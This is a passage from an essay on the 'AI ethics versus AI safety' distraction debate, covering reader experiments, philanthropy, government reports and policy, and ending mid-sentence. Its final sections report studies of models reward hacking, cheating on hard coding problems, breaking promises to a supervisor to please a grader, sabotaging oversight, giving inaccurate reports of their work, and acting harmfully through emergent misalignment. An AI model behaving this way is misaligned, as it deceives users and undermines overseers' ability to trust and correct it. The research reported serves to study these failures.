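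The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1, five-point | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
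| | 3, five-point | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1, five-point | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3, five-point | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2, ten-point | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2, ten-point | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.11 | 0.67 |

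If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The third study repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. Its published estimate and unadjusted P value imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely.

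The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third study, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact.

In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. This goes a little beyond what the three questions show, because a person can think extinction is unlikely and still worry about it most. His coauthor Hoes puts the main result more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

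The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate loss of concern among ordinary readers. But they can't rule out an effect from years of such headlines, and they don't show whether reading about bias makes people worry less about extinction. That would matter to AI safety researchers, who also complain that attention goes elsewhere.

The distraction argument is also about editors, legislators and funders, who have to choose how to use limited space, time and money. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a criticism of public debate as a whole. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that vivid thought experiments could skew the debate by making superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere. That would influence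 what people write and say about AI, which an experiment on readers wouldn't detect.

When the study was published, Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the groups that lobby for AI policy had been distracted. In his view, the ethics and safety coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

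### Which warnings move people to act?

Raising a rating by a quarter of a point is a much smaller effect than getting someone to call a legislator. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth, and see nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. One AI professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues described his reaction to words like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely."

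Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. According to a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part in the work, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The researchers recommend campaigning on everyday concerns, which they expect will create political demand for stronger rules on AI.

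Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. So people on the safety side are advising their own allies to talk more about harms that affect people's own lives. This could bring them closer to AI ethics, but they chose jobs and children because those subjects tested well, and bias is not one of their leading themes. They also use present harms as an "on-ramp" to future ones, as Christian's book does. Some AI ethics researchers might welcome the attention, and others might resent having their subject used this way.

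Another Seismic survey looks even worse for campaigners who talk about extinction. The LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, based on a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The post says this happened despite more messages about existential risk. This is a secondhand account, and such a steep drop could come from a change in the question or in who answered it. Even if concern did fall, that doesn't show the messages caused the drop.

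Some audiences respond to warnings of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. The audience was unusual, though, because its members had chosen to attend and half already put the risk at 50 percent or more.

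In a pilot experiment by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning may say this partly because they think it is expected.

These results are compatible with the message tests, because a warning can persuade people who listen to it and still be a poor way to raise the subject. Both the Harvard event and Wilson's pilot measured people who were already paying attention, while a campaign has to compete with other news for attention.

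### How to test the framing on readers

Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about extinction with headlines about bias, but they did not vary whether an AI did harm by accident or on purpose. An experiment could test that framing by keeping the harm the same and changing only the explanation. For instance, every participant could read that a hiring program had rejected qualified women. One group would read that the program was hostile to women, another that it had copied the company's past decisions, and another that it was too crude to judge a résumé. A control group would get no explanation.

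*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* used a suitable method. ChatGPT drafted short stories about AI risks, and the researchers edited them to keep length and tone consistent, so that only the feature being studied would differ.

Participants would then rate their concern about biased software and loss of control. If the story about copying past decisions raised both ratings, that would support Christian's hope that literalness can connect the two subjects. If the story about crude software raised concern about bias but lowered concern about loss of control, the incapacity claim would be increasing support for AI ethics while reducing support for AI safety.

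The researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought the program wanted. Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which people readily treat AI systems as moral agents, so some readers may see hostility even in a story about an accident. Asking whether the company or its programmers deserved the blame would show whether denying the machine's malice makes readers hold people more or less responsible.

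## Did policy agendas and funding follow the framing?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument on ordinary readers. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, from late 2023, also looked for signs of distraction in policy and funding. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, but complained that people on both sides simply asserted their view.

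The author reviewed five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Each was weak by itself, but the author thought that together they gave some reason to believe that attention to existential risk had not yet diverted attention or money from present harms.

### What the 2023 review found

The author used search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 people, organizations and subjects connected with more immediate harms. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much interest in a topic usually varies), interest rose by an estimated 0.4 standard deviations for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Interest fell by an estimated 0.3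 standard deviations for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". The other ten estimates were too uncertain to tell a rise from a fall.

The author treated copyright as the only subject that existential risk might have displaced, but the 95 percent interval for "AI ethics", from −0.24 to −0.02, was also entirely below zero. Searches for "AI ethics" were still a standard deviation higher after existential risk became a big news story in spring 2023 than in the months before. If the news drew some people away, the general growth of interest in AI more than made up for it.

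The model behind these estimates allows general interest in AI to raise interest in both existential risk and, for example, Bender, but it assumes that no other outside cause affects both. The pause letter could be such a cause, because Bender attacked it in public and gave people who looked it up a reason to look her up as well. The model would wrongly count the resulting interest in her as an effect of interest in existential risk. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, since people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. The author admitted that the model was inaccurate. The search data suggest that interest in present harms did not collapse, but they can't reliably detect a small shift.

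Twitter followings have the same weakness. AI ethics advocates seem to have gained followers faster during and after the news coverage of existential risk. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers. Whittaker had called the fear of AI a ghost story that was hijacking attention, so some of her new followers may have come because of the quarrel.

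The comparison with environmentalism helped AI safety less than its advocates tend to assume. They sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from habitat loss. The author suspected that some conservationists do make this complaint, but that few do because most people who work on climate change agree that its more speculative harms matter. People who work on AI have no such agreement about existential risk.

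The most useful evidence was a list of grants from the Ford and MacArthur Foundations, two major funders of AI ethics groups. The grants vary in length, so the table also gives the amount per year.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million, 5 years | $0.11 million | $1.33 million, 3 years | $0.44 million |
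| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million, 3 years | $0.33 million | $1.10 million, 2 years | $0.55 million |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million, length not given | Unknown | None listed | None |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | None | $0.50 million, 2 years | $0.25 million |
| MacArthur to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million, 2 years | $0.50 million | None listed | None |
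| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million, 2 years | $0.10 million | $0.35 million, 2 years | $0.18 million |

Wherever a foundation gave to the same group in both years, the yearly amount rose, so these funders probably didn't suddenly lose interest. But the list covers only two foundations and three groups, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant. Ford made its 2023 grants in August but may have started work on them before the spring. The author didn't know the month of the MacArthur grants. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

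The author eventually decided that the whole discussion was unimportant. People who call existential risk a distraction mostly think that it isn't real or that nobody can know whether it is, so they would stop arguing about distraction if everyone agreed on the size of the risk. If that is right, the framing could matter to this dispute even though it had no visible effect on searches or grants, because the incapacity claim gives people a reason to think the risk is small, while the indifference claim gives them a reason to think it is large.

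### Where the money has gone since

Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research.

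Giving to technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). As late as March 2026, when the letter came out, Coefficient Giving's leaders thought their AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

Funders concerned with AI's effects on society have also pledged much more than they did in 2023. In October 2025, Omidyar Network (2025) and nine other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the program's five subjects as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

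Humanity AI made its first grants from a shared fund in May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title lists the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute among the recipients, with $500,000 each. Another $3 million will pay for a project that brings people together in libraries to discuss how their communities could have a say in AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call that summer.

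Dividing one side's total by the other's would be misleading, and neither total shows how much money AI ethics research receives. Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments to one field in a single year. Humanity AI's total is a five-year pledge that covers art, schools and jobs as well as the subjects AI ethics researchers study, and its members will make some of the grants through their own programs.

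The growth on both sides counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which AI ethics loses a dollar for every dollar that goes to AI safety. The money also comes from different donors. Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner is Good Ventures, while Humanity AI relies on foundations with long records in the arts, labor and civil rights. If Good Ventures had not funded alignment research, that money probably would not have gone to Gebru's institute.

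But AI ethics could still lose influence while its budget grows. A field whose largest funder increases its giving about sixfold in two years can hire more researchers and advise more governments, and AI ethics may have trouble keeping up. Grant totals can't show how much this matters, because they don't include the grants that foundations decided against or the jobs that young researchers turned down.

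None of these funders gives the framing as its reason. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more because AI is progressing rapidly, transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it expects money from new donors. The first two reasons are close to the opposite of the incapacity claim. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a newer fund that aims mainly to reduce the risk of global catastrophes.

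John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, was making an argument about who has power, rather than how AI fails, when he said the stakes were too high to leave decisions about AI to "a handful of companies and leaders within them".

These funders don't mention wanting to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety either, though some of their money goes to subjects that interest both fields. Humanity AI's work on security covers driverless cars and automated credit decisions, examples that would fit in Shane's talk. But it justifies this work by saying that the people who build and use AI should meet high standards, and it offers no theory of why machines fail. It also gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI to bring together academics, companies, journalists and civil society groups.

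Coefficient Giving has offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Many AI ethics researchers also want to know whom AI will benefit and harm. But Coefficient Giving was already a large funder of global health, so this call for proposals may have little to do with the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety.

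### One category for harm without malice

Government documents are a better place to look for the framing, because their writers have to decide which AI failures to group together. The best example is a series of reports, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of 2024 listed biased outputs among the harms AI was already causing and loss of control among the worst harms it might cause later.

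The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divided the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions cause harm that the user didn't intend, and the report listed three kinds: unreliability, bias and loss of control. A chatbot that gives false medical advice, a model that discriminates by race and a machine that nobody can control therefore appeared under one heading, separate from malicious use, in which people set out to do harm with AI.

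This is close to the message that AI is dumb rather than evil, and it grouped a central concern of AI ethics with a central concern of AI safety. But problems in the same category don't necessarily have the same cause. Faulty brakes and a broken radio are both car malfunctions, but a mechanic would not look for a common cause. Christian's claim that biased and uncontrollable machines have the same underlying problem goes well beyond this classification.

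The shared heading lasted for one full edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the same three divisions but removed bias.

| Edition | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright |
| 2026 | Reliability, loss of control | Jobs, human autonomy |

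The writers said they had narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They wanted to focus on subjects where the evidence is thinnest and to complement the work of other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, that look at AI's wider effects. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The writers dropped bias because of the new scope, and there is no sign that they had come to see it as a different kind of failure.

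In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues still discuss models that make up information, write flawed code and give misleading advice. They call AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems do some hard tasks well but fail at easier ones. Policymakers can therefore take AI's weaknesses seriously without taking up the concerns of AI ethics.

The contributor lists of the two editions are better evidence of unity than the headings. Working on the same long document takes more cooperation than speaking at the same conference. Deborah Raji helped write the 2025 edition three years after she and her colleagues criticized the fear of losing control. Carina Prunkl, who had urged the two communities to clarify their disagreements, was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Charlotte Stix and Sayash Kapoor were in its writing group. Narayanan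 and Stuart Russell were senior advisers for both editions.

Contributing does not require agreement about the danger, however. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Raji is not among the writers of the 2026 edition, but neither are many other 2025 contributors, so her absence is not evidence of a protest.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has one heading for defining a system's purpose and another for checking whether the system "works as specified". The literalness claim is about mistakes in defining the purpose, and the incapacity claim is about systems that don't work as specified. Loss of control has a separate heading, under risk assessment. This arrangement is clearer than "dumb rather than evil", but the popular talks probably had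 little influence on it, because engineers had distinguished specifying a system from verifying it long before 2015.

### Bletchley and the British institute

The organizers of the Bletchley summit chose two main subjects, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. One was misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to prepare a biological attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". Three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, which are all related to existential risk. The fourth was about AI's effects on society, and the *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists bias among its topics, alongside election disruption, crime, online safety and global inequality.

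The organizers said they didn't mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international talks and national governments could deal with these problems better. The Effective Altruism Forum post accepted this reason as plausible, since an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, but still counted the program as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns.

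The summit did not need to portray AI as evil to justify this agenda. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes misalignment as a worry about behavior that developers "did not foresee or intend", with future models developing goals that conflict with human instructions. Because this is the indifference claim, or close to it, the summit took up one part of the framing, but it gave the main subject of AI ethics part of one session in four.

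Some people on the safety side wanted a broader agenda. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, welcomed the mention of fairness, privacy and bias in the declaration that countries signed at the summit. It added that these issues concern many systems already in use, including some that affect vulnerable communities.

An expert quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* came closest to using the framing as common ground. The expert said killer robots were "not top of my worry list", called hype harmful, and listed bias in public services alongside disinformation, cyberattacks and biochemical weapons. But the expert also said that these problems "all require different solutions". People who stop worrying about evil robots and agree on a list of other dangers still have to decide which ones to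 work on.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility that humanity loses control of AI completely. One public body was therefore meant to study the main concerns of both the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

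On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, listed the institute's new priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change.

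Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which named bias as one of the risks the institute would explore, but it could still accurately describe how the staff had spent their time.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a competition that supports ways to reduce discrimination. He also cited the 2025 edition of Bengio's report as a warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. That edition listed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. Kyle used it as a reason to study risks from the models, but he kept bias out of the institute's work.

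Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the change (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Neither objected to security research, and Dudfield said that security and transparency reinforce each other.

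The institute's new list consists mostly of things malicious people might do with AI, which the framing doesn't address. A minister can accept that AI isn't evil and therefore conclude that the government should concentrate on criminals and hostile states. Biased software involves no such enemy, so a security agency can easily leave it out of its work.

### Shared opponents in the United States

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered the concerns of both communities. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that existential risk could draw lawmakers' attention away from existing harms, but she found the order quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced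 bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and election interference.

Biden issued the order only months after the pause letter and the statement on extinction, yet it still addressed bias. That is good evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, which predicts that the government would have neglected bias at that point. The order is weaker evidence that anyone had accepted a common explanation of how AI fails, since officials can put two subjects into a long order without connecting them. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which was a loss for both communities.

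Later that year, the ethics and safety camps had a more direct reason to want the same outcome. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the ban in Congress, and the Future of Life Institute also opposed it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The dispute continued in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

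The two institutes had different reasons to defend the states. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by algorithms that make important decisions about people. New York's legislature had just passed a bill meant to prevent the most capable models from contributing to mass casualties or enormous damage. A ban on state laws threatened both. People who think AI is dangerous because it is incapable and people who think it will soon be too capable could therefore oppose the ban without consulting each other.

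This resembles the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, but it may have involved less cooperation than they hoped for, because two groups can oppose a bill separately. State attorneys general, children's advocates and conservatives who wanted to protect states' power also objected to the ban, so the lopsided vote is weak evidence of how much the two communities achieved.

On this evidence, a shared opponent explains their common positions better than a shared account of AI failure does. The main exception is the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, which put bias and loss of control under one heading, but governments had asked for the report and its writers continued to disagree. Opponents of the ban on state laws did not need to agree on why they wanted Colorado's law and New York's bill, because they could lose both in a single vote.

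## Does "dumb rather than evil" describe the AI systems of 2025 and 2026?

People can oppose a bill together without agreeing on how AI fails. But the "dumb rather than evil" framing can unite AI ethics and AI safety only while people on both sides believe it, and its most popular examples date from 2019 or earlier. At that time, Shane could plausibly blame AI's dangers on its being "not smart enough" and compare it to a worm. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes that description hard to defend and also complicates the claims that AI is merely literal and never malicious.

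### Is AI still "not smart enough"?

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and found it valid. Williams's title credits the mathematician and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the machine, but on either account, a system with the brainpower of a worm could not have contributed to the proof.

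The same generation of models does much worse at ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how AI agents perform on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. When the test first appeared, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, which is a large improvement but still means it fails on most projects.

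The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own employees' tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graph, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

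Epoch had already removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Hong and her colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. A Lean proof is an extreme case of a clearly defined task, because a program can check whether it is right. No program can reliably check whether a graph is clear or a research plan is worth pursuing.

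The incapacity claim is therefore still a good warning to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job to AI. It also still applies to cheap or badly designed software, since advances like Claude proving a theorem don't improve a fraud detector like Michigan's. But it no longer describes AI in general, and people can't infer from it that the strongest systems are too weak to be dangerous.

### Do models still misunderstand what people want?

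The program that built Shane's tower had only the stated goal to work from. Current language models have learned from so much human writing that they can often explain what a programmer meant by a request. Reward hacking has continued anyway, so misunderstanding requests can't be its only cause.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to software tools exploited loopholes in their tasks. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. The two Claude models completed more than 86 percent of their tasks, while GPT-4o completed 79.5 percent and had an exploit rate of 0.9 percent.

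However, how often a model cheats seems to depend on how hard the task is. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on hard programming problems they had not seen before, in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to get the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. A model that rarely cheats on tasks it can do may therefore cheat more often on tasks it can't.

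Gui argues that this is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that did leak answers, and "not a sign of intelligence". This resembles Shane's principle that AI takes the path of least resistance, but applied to models that write excellent code.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. They looked for reward-seeking, which is more specific than reward hacking. A model is reward-seeking, in their sense, to the extent that it represents its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and adjusts its behavior to what it has learned the grader rewards. Shane's tower exploits its reward but isn't reward-seeking, because nothing in it represents a grader.

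Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents covered both preferences because a model trained only on descriptions of the grader might infer that the developers or users wanted the same thing.

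Both copies then did a coding exercise in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or complete the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards completion | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
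| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. But after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, the same model broke its promise only 9 percent of the time, which suggests that its good behavior depended on what it had learned about the grader.

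Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law.

These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. o3 is also an old model, but Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from newer ones, including an evaluation by the group METR. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

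The literalness claim is still accurate about training, because training strengthens whatever scores well. It is less accurate about the finished model, which can disregard a request rather than take it too literally. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asks for an odd number, and the model explicitly disregards the request because the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even numbers.

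Shane's remedy was to learn to communicate with AI. That makes sense for a résumé sorter that learned from the wrong records, but a clearer request wouldn't help if the model already represents the request correctly and instead produces what the grader scores highly. The developers would have to change what they reward or how they train the model.

### Can a model behave maliciously without malice?

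In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), these included telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for humanity to be eradicated. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behavior "emergent misalignment".

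Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes. When they presented the insecure code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, even though little had changed except the code's apparent purpose. A machine that had learned only to write insecure code would have done so in both cases and behaved normally otherwise.

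*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect at OpenAI after training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

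To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

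According to this explanation, a language model learns to write in the voices of many characters, and training it on bad answers strengthens the worst of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on internal patterns common to four unrelated kinds of bad training. Blocking these patterns during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers emphasize the intent implied by the data or the training process itself more, and that no one has yet fairly tested the explanations against each other.

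Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on artificial questions and answers with the same content reliably made them misaligned, while training them on the stories themselves did not. Practice at answering like a villain seems to have mattered more than exposure to stories about one.

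Writers who told the public to forget *The Terminator* were right that a machine needs no hatred to be dangerous, but they didn't foresee that a model might learn to answer like a movie villain, which it can do without a villain's feelings. The effect can also be shallow. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to reverse the damage from training a model on insecure code.

Some of the apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the usual test has another AI judge a small set of answers, sometimes to fewer than ten questions. They also note that the test can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A fine-tuned model might give dangerous medical advice because its behavior has changed or because it has become worse at medicine.

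They therefore built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, and measured ability and coherence separately. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of bad training data, 12 of which had a matching set with good answers to the same questions. Training on the good answers had almost no effect, so the harmful content caused the bad behavior rather than fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could still misbehave in very different ways.

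Most of these researchers deliberately trained their models on bad examples. It would be more worrying if a model learned reward hacking during normal training and then misbehaved elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became more broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such training can make models treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

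Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Højmark and colleagues also describe a partial remedy, which is to change the instructions during training so that the rewarded behavior conflicts less with what people asked for. Like presenting the insecure code as course material, this changes what the behavior appears to be for. Højmark and colleagues warn that undesirable effects can still follow.

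Problems have also appeared in a model that OpenAI meant to sell. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within the limits of its authority and of reporting what it had done.

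A model may give an inaccurate report without intending to deceive. It might, for example, have learned to announce success because graders rewarded it for doing so. The result is much the same for the person relying on the report. "AI isn't evil" is reasonable as a statement about feelings, which none of these experiments detected, but it misleads listeners who take it to mean that AI does harm only by misunderstanding or by accident.

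### Do capable models fail on purpose or at random?

A third possibility is that models fail without pursuing any goal, good or bad. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and measuring how much their errors varied. They divided the error into two parts:

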